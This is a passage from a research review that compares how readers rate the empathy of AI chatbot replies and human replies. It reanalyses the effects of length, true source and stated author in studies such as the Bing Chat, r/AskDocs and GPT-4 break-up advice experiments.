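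The replies differed most in how rushed they seemed. The physicians' replies averaged 2.42 and the chatbot's 1.11, a standardised difference (*d*) of 1.82. The chatbot's replies scored higher for personalised listening (1.57) and collaborative language (1.56). Validation differed half as much (0.79), and reassurance less still (0.44). The physicians gave slightly more orders, and both used equal amounts of medical jargon. These effect sizes use paired differences, so they are not comparable with the pooled 0.87 for empathy ratings.

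The researchers then combined features that tended to occur together and tested how well these groups predicted the empathy ratings that online participants gave the same replies. One group, which they called relationship-oriented, included validation, reassurance, listening and praise for seeking help. The combined features explained 62% of the variance in empathy ratings for the physicians' replies but only 22% for the chatbot's. The relationship-oriented group predicted higher ratings for both sources.

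Some physicians wrote warmly and others curtly, and readers rated the warmer replies higher. It is much less clear why one chatbot reply scores higher than another. Chance variation in the ratings is not enough to explain this contrast between the sources, because about as many participants rated each one. The coders may have missed what distinguishes replies that are already polite and unhurried, such as whether the advice suits the problem. Each percentage describes differences among replies from a single source, so neither shows how much of the chatbot's lead over physicians wording explains.

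### Length

Chatbots could be getting higher empathy ratings because of length alone, since a 17-word reply is bound to seem rushed and a long one may look like a sign of effort. Chatbots write long replies by default. Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, put 100 questions from a paid telehealth site to two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 889 words, GPT-4o 477 and the site's physicians 194, which is still nearly four times as much as the volunteers on r/AskDocs write. Hardly any of the chatbots' extra text was emotional, and neutral, factual sentences dominated all of the physicians' replies and 99 of each chatbot's 100. The study did not ask readers for empathy ratings, but it shows how much reply lengths can differ when nobody controls them.

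The most direct test is to shorten the chatbot's replies. In *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions*, Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues (2024) took ten questions from patients' electronic messages and had ChatGPT write both full and brief answers. Medical students rated the chatbot's answers 2.9 out of 5 for empathy on average, compared with 2.0 for answers from surgeons and other clinicians. According to Howcroft and colleagues, the full answers scored higher than the clinicians' answers, but the brief ones did not score significantly differently from the clinicians' (*P* = 0.125).

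That result is weaker than it looks, because with only ten questions a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The published figures also conflict. Soroudi reported in a conference abstract on the same work that the brief answers scored higher than the clinicians' (*P* < 0.001). But the average given there for the brief answers is identical to the one for all the chatbot's answers, which may be a copying error.

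Muthukumar (2025), in *Empathy AI in healthcare*, had 30 people rate replies to nine scenarios by ChatGPT, Claude and British healthcare workers. Length accounted for about 48% of the variation in average compassion scores, but the chatbots generally wrote longer replies, so this figure also reflects other differences between chatbot and human replies. Length was nearly equal in one scenario, about a trip cancelled because a friend was ill, where the chatbots' replies and the human one differed by only 37 characters. The human writer said they didn't mind missing the trip, had only been going to please someone else, and looked forward to some family gossip. Claude's reply expressed sympathy that the friend felt unwell and offered food, medicine and company. The chatbots scored 4.3 and the human writer 2.7. Although 80% of raters could tell which reply came from a chatbot, they still liked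 it.

The comparison with hired writers is the strongest evidence that length is not the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 wrote much shorter replies than the hired writers, averaging 147 and 166 words against 234, and still scored higher. GPT-4 Turbo's replies were as long on average as the writers' but scored no better than those of the other two models. A trial with cancer patients may point the same way. The Center to Advance Palliative Care's *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer* reports that the patients preferred AI-written statements to those of palliative care physicians, and names positive language as a possible reason. According to the registry entry on Syfrah (2025), apparently for the same trial, both statements were brief, and the AI and the physician worked from the same instructions. Half of the surveys named the true author, so the comparison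 was probably not fully blinded.

Length probably widens the gap in empathy ratings when the human replies are very short, as on r/AskDocs. It does not explain why readers prefer a 150-word reply from a model to a 234-word reply from a psychology graduate.

### A blend of many writers

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Thornton compares empathic AI to the wisdom of the crowd, which suggests why a predictable reply might score well. In Francis Galton's classic example, from a livestock fair in 1906, the average of hundreds of guesses at an animal's weight came very close to the true weight. If each guess is the true weight plus an independent error, the errors partly cancel in the average. With *n* guesses and a typical error of σ, the average is typically off by σ/√*n*. For example, if 100 people are each off by about 50 kilograms, their average will typically be off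 by about 5 kilograms.

Individual replies have faults too, such as a clumsy joke or a lecture. These differ from person to person, so a model trained on a huge number of replies should reproduce what the replies have in common and lose most of the faults. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy," Thornton says in Dartmouth's *Quoted* (2026).

The tactic counts give this some support. The order of tactics by frequency was almost the same for the models as for the hired writers, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, but the models used common tactics even more often and rare ones even less. Paraphrasing appeared in 91.0% of the writers' replies and 97% to 100% of the models', while self-disclosure appeared in 17.2% of the writers' replies and none of the models'. This looks more like a majority vote than an average, with the model doing at each point what most of the writers would do.

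More than two thirds of the Reddit users told a story of their own, so a plain blend of popular Reddit comments would contain many personal stories. The models' replies contain none, which suggests that something besides blending shaped them. Developers also train chatbots on people's judgements of which answers are better, and this selects for wording that raters like. A model trained this way would do well in a rating experiment even if blending had cancelled no errors.

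Averaging also keeps the errors that most writers share. If nearly everybody reassures too early, the blend will too, and readers with the same habit won't rate it lower for that. Thornton's argument could be tested without AI by having an editor merge 20 people's replies into one and checking whether readers prefer the result to most of the 20. If they did not, selection by raters would be the better explanation. Under either explanation, a model can outscore most individual writers just by avoiding what lowers their ratings.

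### The same template many times over

Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening has far more chance to notice a formula than a person who rates eight replies by different writers. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect the cadence to become noticeable after several interactions, but they did not test this, and their raters each saw too few replies to show it. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, whose participants read only one reply each, suggests that the chatbot's phrases may please partly because patients seldom hear them from doctors. If so, the advantage should shrink as such phrases spread through medical messages, though this is also untested.

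Familiarity could have the opposite effect. Muthukumar suggests that people may get used to limitless empathy from machines and start holding other people to a standard they can't meet. Gueorguieva and colleagues likewise ask whether people will begin to expect the template from their friends and write in it themselves. Regular users may not keep getting the same template, though, because a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may adjust to what a user likes. The study tested models without such memory.

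Testing this would mean following the same people over weeks of conversation and comparing a model that keeps to the template with one that varies it. Ratings might fall because the wording has become stale, or because users notice that the replies depend too little on what they wrote. One of GPT-4 Turbo's replies in the study shows the second problem. Responding to someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm, it apologised, paraphrased, validated their passion for the game and then listed six strategies, starting with time limits and breathing exercises and ending with seeing a therapist.

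## Experiments that vary the real author and the stated author separately

Blinded ratings measure how readers judge a chatbot's wording, and a crossed design also measures how much the label changes that judgement. Teams that have run crossed experiments mostly agree that readers prefer the AI text, but they disagree about how much the AI label reduces that preference.

### Replies to people's own problems

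*AI can help people feel heard* set the pattern for these experiments. Yin and colleagues studied people who received the replies instead of observers. Participants recorded a spoken description of a complicated situation in their own lives, such as losing a job or deciding whether to repair a truck or buy a new one. The team kept the 501 of 540 participants whose descriptions were detailed enough. Some received a reply from another participant, who had been told to make them feel understood, and the others received one from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. The team matched the lengths of the two kinds of reply, so length cannot explain the chatbot's lead.

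In the last stage, 456 people read the reply to their own situation and were told, truly or falsely, that it came from another person or from Bing Chat. They rated on seven-point scales how much it made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. The score for feeling heard is the average of the six ratings.

A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* ("Experiments and statistical analysis practice"), reruns the analysis on the team's open data. Bing Chat's replies averaged 5.74 for feeling heard and the human replies 5.17, a source effect of 0.57. Replies labelled human averaged 5.81 and replies labelled AI 5.13, a label effect of 0.68. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for either difference (*p* < 0.001 for both). The course does not print the four cell means, but its averages and group comparisons imply roughly these values:

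| | Label: human | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Source: Bing Chat** | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| **Source: human** | 5.5 | 4.8 |

Bing Chat's text scored about 0.6 points higher than human text under either label, and the AI label lowered scores for both by about 0.7 points. With truthful labels, Bing Chat's text scored 5.4 and human text scored 5.5. The standardised difference is −0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.20), which is compatible with no difference or a modest lead for either side.

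Later papers have described this result loosely. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that the AI advantage "disappeared" when participants believed that an AI had replied, but Bing Chat's text still led by 0.43 standard deviations when both texts carried the AI label. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026), apparently referring to the same experiment, states that the superiority of the AI replies "was reversed" once participants realised their origin. The lead over truthfully labelled human replies did vanish, but the data do not show a reversal.

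The difference between truthfully labelled AI and human replies also depends on the question. The table gives the two effects in points, their difference, and the standardised difference between these AI and human replies.

| Outcome | Source effect | Label effect | S − L | Truthful labels, *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply was accurate | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.26 (*p* = 0.051) |
| The responder understood me | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.01 (*p* = 0.93) |
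| Feeling heard | 0.57 | 0.68 | −0.11 | −0.08 (*p* = 0.56) |
| Connection to the responder | 0.64 | 0.93 | −0.29 | −0.17 (*p* = 0.18) |

The source effect hardly changes from row to row, while the label effect almost triples. Recipients can check from the text whether a reply sums up what they said, but how close they feel to the responder, or how much they trust the responder, depends on who they think it is, and the label changes that. A team that had asked only about accuracy might have concluded that AI keeps its lead when people know they are reading AI, whereas asking only about connection would have given a result that leaned towards human responders.

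Bing Chat's text may have done well partly because it offered more emotional support. In a follow-up study, raters scored it higher than the human replies on emotional support (5.76 against 4.64) and lower on practical support (3.28 against 4.31). Recipients felt more heard when a reply offered more emotional support, but practical support had almost no relation to feeling heard (a correlation of −0.02). Bing Chat and the human responders also estimated how strongly each person felt six basic emotions. Bing Chat's estimates were closer to the person's own ratings for happiness, sadness, fear and disgust, but by at most a third of a point on average. Both were equally far off for anger.

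### Attitudes to the chatbot

People who thought well of Bing Chat lost less from the AI label. The rerun fits this equation to the scores, where *H* is 1 under the human label and 0 under the AI label, and *A* is the person's attitude to Bing Chat, with answers from −3 to 3:

feeling heard = 4.87 + 0.90*H* + 0.57*A* − 0.41*HA*

The AI label therefore lowers the rating by 0.90 − 0.41*A* points for a person with attitude *A*. The drop is 0.90 points at an attitude of 0, 0.49 at 1, and 0.08 at 2.

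These results don't establish that the penalty will fade as people warm to chatbots, because feeling heard could have influenced attitudes rather than the other way round. The attitude questions come after the ratings in the data file. If participants also answered them in that order, a person who felt heard by a reply labelled as Bing Chat's would have had a reason to like Bing Chat, while a person who credited the reply to a human would not. That alone would tie attitude to feeling heard more closely under the AI label, which is the pattern in the equation. An experiment would have to measure attitudes days before the ratings to tell these explanations apart.

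The label also affected ratings of the reply far more than it affected recipients' moods. It explained 6% of the variation in feeling heard, but only about 0.6% of the variation in hope and 0.3% in momentary loneliness, and neither of these smaller effects was distinguishable from chance. The actual source made small but significant differences to hope and distress and none to loneliness. According to the University of Southern California, where the three authors worked, a large part of their motivation was what they called a loneliness epidemic, but a single written reply may be too little to change how lonely someone is.

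### Patients' questions and a physician's name

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall used the r/AskDocs replies for a crossed experiment in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*. They presented each of the replies that their assistants coded, to 65 questions, as either a physician's or a chatbot's. Each of 1,454 online participants read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer from 1 to 5. The averages for empathy were:

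| | Label: physician | Label: chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Source: ChatGPT** | AH = 3.65 | AA = 3.30 |
| **Source: physician** | HH = 2.58 | HA = 2.33 |

The source effect is:

S = ½ [(3.65 − 2.58) + (3.30 − 2.33)] = ½ (1.07 + 0.97) = 1.02

The label effect is much smaller:

L = ½ [(3.65 − 3.30) + (2.58 − 2.33)] = ½ (0.35 + 0.25) = 0.30

Subtracting one from the other gives the comparison under truthful labels:

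AA − HH = S − L = 1.02 − 0.30 = 0.72

The interaction is 0.97 − 1.07 = −0.10, which is not significant. ChatGPT's text thus kept most of its lead when participants knew where both texts came from, because the label lowered its rating by less than a third of the amount that the wording had raised it. In the Bing Chat experiment, the label lowered the rating by slightly more than the wording had raised it.

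The other ratings follow the same pattern, with one difference of degree.

| Rating | Source effect | Label effect | Truthful labels (AA − HH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Empathy | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| How good the answer was | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Wanting a doctor to respond like this | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Trust in the answer | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

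The label affected ratings of trust most and quality of information least, much as it had affected connection more than accuracy among people who received Bing Chat's responses. But here the label also signals expertise, and a patient has good reason to trust a physician's answer about blood pressure more than a chatbot's, regardless of empathy. The effect of 0.30 on empathy may therefore partly reflect respect for medical training, and a label such as "another forum user" might have produced a smaller effect.

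The published figures are inconsistent. In a separate comparison of the two sources, Ruben and colleagues report average empathy ratings of 3.25 for ChatGPT and 2.60 for physicians. Each average should fall between that source's ratings under the two labels (3.30 and 3.65 for ChatGPT, 2.33 and 2.58 for physicians), but neither does. The paper does not explain the mismatch. If the smaller gap of 0.65 is correct, S − L falls from 0.72 to about 0.35, so ChatGPT would still lead under truthful labels, but by about half as much.

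Ruben and colleagues call both effects large because partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.60 for source and 0.17 for label. These shares are based on the average ratings for each question, which vary less than individual ratings, so the same gap in points accounts for a larger share. In the Bing Chat experiment, which used individual ratings, the label's share was only 0.06, even though the label lowered ratings by a larger part of the scale. The gaps in points are therefore a better guide than the word "large" for comparing the two experiments.

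### Advice on a break-up

Festor and colleagues reach a very different conclusion about the label. They ran two preregistered experiments, with final samples of 641 and 500 people. Each participant rated five pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible break-up, drawn at random from 50 written by people and 50 by GPT-4. The label a participant saw stayed the same for all five. In Experiment 1, the label was human, AI or absent. Experiment 2 dropped the unlabelled group and repeated the label on every page, next to an icon of a person or a robot.

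Raters scored each text from 1 to 5 on four statements, one about satisfaction with the advice (which the paper calls overall quality) and one for each of the three components of empathy. The paper reports no significant label effect in Experiment 1. In Experiment 2, the AI label lowered overall quality (*d* = 0.26) and emotional empathy (*d* = 0.21, though the published means imply about 0.28). From this, Festor and colleagues conclude that presumed authorship does not affect ratings of cognitive and motivational empathy. Their general discussion describes the penalty as limited to overall quality, which omits their result for emotional empathy.

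Applying the same arithmetic to their cell means gives a less clear-cut picture.

| Rating | Experiment | Source effect | Label effect | Truthful labels (AA − HH) | *p* for label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.038 |
| | 2 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Cognitive empathy | 1 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.195 |
| | 2 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Emotional empathy | 1 | −0.10 | 0.13 | −0.23 | 0.316 |
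| | 2 | −0.06 | 0.33 | −0.39 | 0.002 |
| Motivational empathy | 1 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.059 |
| | 2 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.012 |

Each label effect averages two comparisons, one for AI text and one for human text, and all 16 comparisons favour the human label. The comparisons are not independent, because the same people answered all four questions, but such a consistent pattern would be unlikely to appear twice if the label made no difference.

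Much of the paper's conclusion depends on its significance threshold. Festor and colleagues decided in advance to count a result as significant only if *p* was below 0.01 after correcting for the number of tests. This is a reasonable way to avoid false positives, but a result that misses a strict threshold is not evidence of no effect. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, all four label effects in Experiment 2 would be significant, along with overall quality in Experiment 1.

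The effects are also about as large as the one Ruben and colleagues emphasise, although one team concluded that authorship mattered and the other that it mostly did not. On five-point scales, the AI label lowered empathy ratings by 0.30 points in the medical experiment. In Experiment 2, it lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.29 and emotional empathy by 0.33. Only the label effects for cognitive and motivational empathy, at 0.19 and 0.20, are noticeably smaller.

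Festor and colleagues suggest that their single-item measures may have hidden a real effect, since earlier work by Rubin and colleagues used several items for each component. Random error in a single item can make an effect harder to detect because it widens the spread of ratings, but it does not shift the average gap, so it does not explain why the gap in points is small. It does shrink the standardised difference. The observed value is the true one multiplied by √*r*, where *r* is the reliability of the measure, the share of its variation that is not error. With a reliability of 0.6, a true *d* of 0.30 would appear as about 0.23.

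The wording of the items could matter more. The statement for emotional empathy was "The author seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". An AI has never been left by a partner, so participants could rate this item almost entirely from the label. The statement for cognitive empathy was about whether the author had detected the friend's feelings, which participants could judge from the text alone. This fits Experiment 2, where the label effect was 0.33 for emotional empathy and 0.19 for cognitive empathy, although in Experiment 1 the two were almost equal.

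### Texts chosen for sounding human

The choice of texts may have weakened the label's effect. Festor and colleagues took them from an earlier study that asked people and GPT-4 to write texts that would pass as human-written. Readers then scored each text from 1 (definitely AI) to 5 (definitely human). Festor and colleagues kept the 50 highest-scoring texts from each source. The human texts averaged 4.87 and GPT-4's averaged 4.40.

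They did this to reduce differences in style between the sources, but it also meant that the advice in the AI condition had few of the habits that people associate with chatbots. If part of the usual penalty comes from readers looking for those habits once they know about the AI, participants would have found few of them in these texts. Some participants may also not have believed the label.

Selection may also have affected the source effect, though the direction is less obvious. The human texts were selected for sounding human, not for being kind or useful. Bluntness and careless spelling can make a text sound human, so the selected texts may not have been the most empathic that people wrote. GPT-4's texts came from instructions that an ordinary user would not give. The source effects of 0.32 to 0.67 for cognitive and motivational empathy are therefore based on unusual texts from both people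 and GPT-4.

The unlabelled group in Experiment 1 helps separate a penalty for the AI label from a bonus for the human one. Averaged over the four statements and both sources, ratings without a label were 0.03 points below those with the human label, while ratings with the AI label were 0.14 below. Most of the small gap therefore seems to come from the AI label. That makes sense if readers assumed that a person had written such human-sounding advice unless told otherwise. With texts in a recognisable chatbot style, unlabelled ratings might be closer to those with the AI label.

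Participants in these experiments were also observers, and Festor and colleagues point out that people in acute need of empathy might react to the label differently. The label effect was larger among people who received Bing Chat's responses to their own problems. But they also answered different questions about different texts, so the comparison cannot show that having a problem of their own caused the larger effect.

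The stronger presentation of the label in Experiment 2 may also have increased its effects. All four label effects were larger than in Experiment 1, and the effect on emotional empathy rose from 0.13 to 0.33. Participants also misremembered the label less often, although such a prominent label may have created demand characteristics. The source effects on overall quality and cognitive empathy rose too, so some of the increase in the label effects may just be variation between samples.

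The paper gives the source effect for motivational empathy in Experiment 2 as *d* = 0.68, which needs correcting because the published means and standard deviations imply about 0.38. The larger figure was probably copied by mistake, since its confidence interval is the same as the one for cognitive empathy.

### ChatGPT's dating advice

*Me vs. the machine?* (Osborne and Bailey, 2025) varied source and label in separate studies. Festor and colleagues cite its results as a contrast to their own. The researchers asked online workers and ChatGPT how to advise a friend who found it difficult to be authentic while dating. In one study, 168 participants rated ChatGPT's reply and one of 95 human replies without being told who wrote either. In another, 527 participants rated the same ChatGPT reply, labelled as the work of either ChatGPT or another online worker. Participants rated the advice's effectiveness,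 quality and authenticity on a seven-point scale, but did not rate its empathy.

| Rating | ChatGPT's lead, no labels | Cost of the ChatGPT label |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Quality | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Authenticity | 0.39 | 0.76 |

Nobody rated human text under either label, and the two studies recruited from different platforms, so these columns can't be read as source and label effects from one crossed design. As a rough guide only, the figures suggest that under truthful labels ChatGPT would keep a clear lead in quality but lose its lead in authenticity. The label again mattered more for authenticity, which depends on the author, than for quality, which concerns the advice itself.

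In two further studies, participants rated ChatGPT's reply alongside advice they had written themselves. They gave the reply 5.25 for authenticity in the study where they knew it came from ChatGPT, and 5.94 in the study that attributed it to another worker. This is consistent with the label experiment, though Osborne and Bailey did not randomly assign people between the two studies. The main weakness is that all these label comparisons used a single four-sentence reply. Additional studies with advice from Claude and Gemini found the same lead without labels, but the request contained the word "authentic", which may have drawn attention to that quality.

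### Disagreements about direction and about size

The disagreement over the label is about the size of its effect. In all these experiments, the average rating was higher when participants believed that a person had written the text. Because the scales differ in length, the differences are given here as percentages of the range from the lowest to the highest possible rating. The AI label lowered ratings of feeling heard by 11% of the scale's range in the Bing Chat experiment and ratings of empathy by 8% in the medical one. In the break-up experiments, it lowered ratings of the three components of empathy by 3% to 4% in Experiment 1 and by 5% to 8% in Experiment 2. Festor and colleagues have good evidence that the effect can be small, but not that it is absent.

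For most outcomes, the source effect also differs in size but not direction. It was 10% of the scale for feeling heard and 26% for empathy in the medical experiment. Emotional empathy is the exception, because Festor and colleagues found slightly higher ratings for the human texts in both experiments. Those differences could easily be due to chance, so they show no clear lead for either source.

When the labels are truthful, the experiments disagree about whether AI or human replies score higher. ChatGPT's answers scored higher than the forum physicians' by 18% of the scale, whereas Bing Chat's replies scored 2% lower than those of other participants. About 16 points of this 20-point difference come from the source effects and only 4 from the label effects, though the split is approximate because the items and participants also differed. The results could therefore diverge without the label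 being much harsher in one experiment than in the other. The Bing Chat experiment compared the chatbot with people who were told to make the recipient feel understood and who wrote replies of similar length. The medical experiment compared ChatGPT with physicians who had often answered a stranger in a sentence or two.

In the break-up experiments, GPT-4's advice under truthful labels scored higher than people's for cognitive and motivational empathy but lower for emotional empathy, by 0.23 points in Experiment 1 and 0.39 in Experiment 2. Festor and colleagues did not test these particular gaps. In both experiments, more than half of the gap in emotional empathy comes from the label, so it reflects what readers think an AI can feel more than how GPT-4 writes.

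## Experiments that show the same reply under different author labels

A crossed experiment needs human writers, and its results depend on how well those people write. Some teams avoid this by showing every participant AI-written replies and changing only the stated author. If they assign the labels at random, any gap in average ratings beyond chance must come from the label, because both groups get equally good replies.

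An experiment that shows the same AI reply under different labels measures only how much higher the reply is rated when labeled human than when labeled AI (AH − AA). It cannot show whether readers would have preferred a reply written by a person. In the Bing Chat experiment, the AI label lowered the chatbot's ratings to the level of the human writers' ratings. If the human replies had been weaker, the chatbot would still have been rated higher despite the same penalty.

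### Replies said to come from another participant

Rubin and colleagues used this design in their nine studies. Zhao (2025) quotes the procedure in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. The researchers told some participants that they were paired with an AI and others that they were paired with another participant. Participants described a recent emotional experience and then waited 60 seconds, supposedly while their partner composed a response. Everyone then received a reply from GPT-4, which was instructed to address the specific experience and include all three components of empathy. Because both groups waited the same amount of time, participants could not use speed to tell a person from a machine.

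Participants who believed that a person had replied rated general empathy higher (*d* = 0.34). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating under the human label is higher than about 63% of ratings under the AI label. The difference was *d* = 0.43 for "positivity resonance", an average of three ratings: mutual warmth and concern, a mutual sense of feeling energised and uplifted, and mutual trust and respect. Those items describe a relationship between two parties, so it makes sense that the stated author mattered at least as much for them as for general empathy.

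Festor and colleagues describe some of the replies in this research as human-written, but AI wrote all of them.

The label effect persisted when Rubin and colleagues varied the length of the replies, the delay before they arrived and the language model. The effect therefore does not seem to depend on one model's style, or on how plausible it is that a stranger could read a story and answer it within a minute. Replies with the human label also left participants with more positive and fewer negative emotions. The label had no clear effect on hope or loneliness in the Bing Chat experiment, but that experiment was much smaller and measured different feelings.

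### Understanding, sharing and caring

In later studies, the team had the AI write replies that each emphasised one component of empathy. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that replies emphasising cognitive empathy got almost the same ratings under both labels. Replies emphasising affective or motivational empathy scored higher when participants believed a person had written them.

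As in the crossed experiments, the label mattered less for what recipients can check from the text. For example, someone who narrowly failed an exam can check "missing by two marks must sting" against what happened, but not "I feel so sad reading this" or "I really want things to go better for you".

The results are less consistent when participants rate all three components separately than when they read replies built around one of them. Zhao reports that the pattern did not appear in these ratings in Study 1a but did in Study 1b. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, the label effect was largest for emotional empathy, as one would expect, but no larger for motivational empathy than for cognitive empathy. The evidence for a special penalty is therefore stronger for emotional empathy than for motivational empathy.

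### A student's replication

Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated Study 1a for a course in late 2025, using a different model and an older sample.

| | Original Study 1a | Zhao's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 725 | 272 |
| Age | mean 28.4 | median 46.5 |
| Women | 53% | 64.7% |
| Model | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| General empathy, *d* | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Positivity resonance, *d* | 0.43 | 0.37 |

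Zhao recruited 348 people and excluded 76, mostly for failing an attention check. Eight of the 76 were excluded because they had received replies that missed the point, such as an explanation of natal charts for someone who had mentioned asking about them. The remaining 272 gave the study roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

According to the printed test output, general empathy averaged 9.15 out of 10 under the human label and 8.46 under the AI label, though the accompanying prose gives different averages. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.70 points (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 1.07). The effect size was *d* = 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original study, but an approximate interval around 0.47 runs from 0.23 to 0.71 and includes 0.34, so the difference does not show that the effect has grown. Both averages are close to the top of the scale, so participants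 found the AI-labelled replies very empathic, but less so than the same kind of reply labelled as human.

The gap was significant for affective and motivational empathy but not for cognitive empathy (*p* = 0.078). This resembles the pattern in the later studies by Rubin and colleagues but supports it only weakly, because a significant gap and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other, and Zhao does not report a test of that difference.

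### When people suspect that AI helped

Some participants in the human-label group suspected that AI had helped with the reply, though nobody had suggested this to them. AI had in fact written all of it. Rubin and colleagues found that the more these participants believed AI had helped, the less empathic and supportive they judged the reply to be.

Zhao asked about the same belief on a scale from 0 (no help from the other source) to 10 (heavy help), and did not reproduce the result. Zhao compared how steeply ratings fell with suspicion of AI help under the human label and with suspicion of human help under the AI label. The two slopes differed by −0.22 points per standard deviation of suspicion, which was not significant (*p* = 0.28).

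The original finding, however, concerns only the slope under the human label. From Zhao's printed coefficients, that slope is −0.09 − 0.22 = −0.31 points. Because the two groups contained different people, the variance of the difference between the slopes is the sum of their separate variances. The standard error of the human-label slope is therefore √(0.204² − 0.143²), or about 0.145, which places the slope a little more than two standard errors below zero (*p* ≈ 0.03). Although Zhao's own test was not significant, the data somewhat favour the original result, but there are too few to settle the question, and the analysis was exploratory.

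Even a reliable slope would not show that suspicion lowers ratings, because nobody assigned people to be suspicious. A participant who finds a reply bland may conclude both that it lacks empathy and that AI helped write it. Conversations from a crisis helpline in India suggest that this happens. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 75,777 WhatsApp chats, all with trained human counsellors, and found 1,157 in which the client suspected AI. The suspicion often followed unanswered questions, repetitive or impersonal messages, or long delays, which are reasons to be dissatisfied with a counsellor whether or not AI is involved.

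The clients' comments also show that suspicion matters to people in distress. In 250 of the chats the client explicitly wanted a human, in two the client wanted an AI, and in 226 the client described AI as lacking empathy. Most counsellors offered reassurance, and a little over half of the clients they reassured then seemed less suspicious. When counsellors steered back to the client's problem without answering, about half of the clients kept pressing, became frustrated or left.

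To test whether suspicion itself lowers ratings, researchers would have to randomly choose which participants to make suspicious, for instance by telling some of them that their human partner had access to a chatbot.

### Medical advice from a doctor, a chatbot or both

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, included a label for joint authorship. Participants in two experiments, with 1,050 and 1,230 people, read four short exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and reflux disease. One group believed a physician had written the answers, another believed an AI had, and a third believed the two had worked together. The third label was accurate for all three groups, because a physician had edited, expanded and checked text from ChatGPT.

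In the first experiment, participants rated advice under the physician's label as more empathetic than advice under the AI label (by 0.27 standard deviations) or the joint label (by 0.26). Empathy ratings were no higher under the joint label than under the AI label. Reliability ratings showed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.28 and 0.29, but the label made no difference to how easy the advice was to understand. The second experiment, on a sample representative of the British population, replicated these results and found that people were also less willing to follow the advice when they believed that AI was involved.

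Adding a doctor to the AI label did not restore any of the lost ratings, which suggests that the absence of a doctor's expertise does not fully explain the label effect in medical settings. But the joint label may have made the doctor's role seem minor. In the second experiment, it described a chatbot whose answers a doctor had "revised and supplemented", so readers may have pictured a quick check at the end. Ratings might be higher if the label said that a doctor wrote the answer and used AI to improve the wording.

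The participants were observers who had to take the perspective of the patients in the exchanges, so we cannot tell from the effect of 0.27 how a worried patient would react. At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. Their stated preferences had little influence on this choice, perhaps because people can be curious about a tool whose advice they would hesitate to follow. In the physician group 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% in the AI group and 22.9% in the joint group, and the physician group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

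### Feelings, effort and commitment

The psychologist Anat Perry, a co-author of the nine studies, offered two explanations for the AI penalty in 2023, which *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* quotes. One is that a reader who knows that AI produced the words can no longer sense that anyone shares their pain or joy. The other is that AI spends no time or emotion on a reply, so the reply cannot show that the recipient matters. Perry has since added a third, about what empathy predicts. (Demand characteristics are a rival explanation that involves no belief about empathy.)

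The best evidence for the explanation based on feelings is that the label hardly affected cognitive replies. Interview responses are also consistent with it. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), most interviewees said that human and AI empathy differ fundamentally in resonating and caring, though they did not dismiss AI empathy altogether. One said that a chatbot was "just understanding on a theoretical level", while a person could connect the experience with their own.

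Beliefs about an AI's motives can also change how empathetic it seems. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* describes an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who led people to believe that an AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Those who expected caring motives found it more empathetic than the others did. The author was an AI in every group, so the word "AI" cannot explain the difference. The result suggests that people care whether the author means well, and that they will believe an AI does if someone tells them so.

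*The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder made. Perceived human effort strongly predicted ratings of empathy, trust and support. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) makes the related argument that effort is an "honest signal", one that is reliable because it is hard to fake. The work of finding words for a feeling is some evidence that the feeling exists. When AI supplies the words, the recipient can't tell whether the sender feels deeply or merely knows what to say.

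But a belief that AI makes little effort does not always lower ratings. In *Know Your Author* (2026), people who read a short story labelled as AI-written thought it had taken far less time to write and refine than did people who read the same story under a human label. Those who assumed more time also enjoyed the story more, yet the label had almost no effect on average enjoyment. Readers who enjoyed the story may also have inferred from its quality that someone had worked hard on it, so enjoyment may have raised their time estimates. Judging from the text, participants in the experiments by Wenger and colleagues even rated AI replies as more effortful than human ones.

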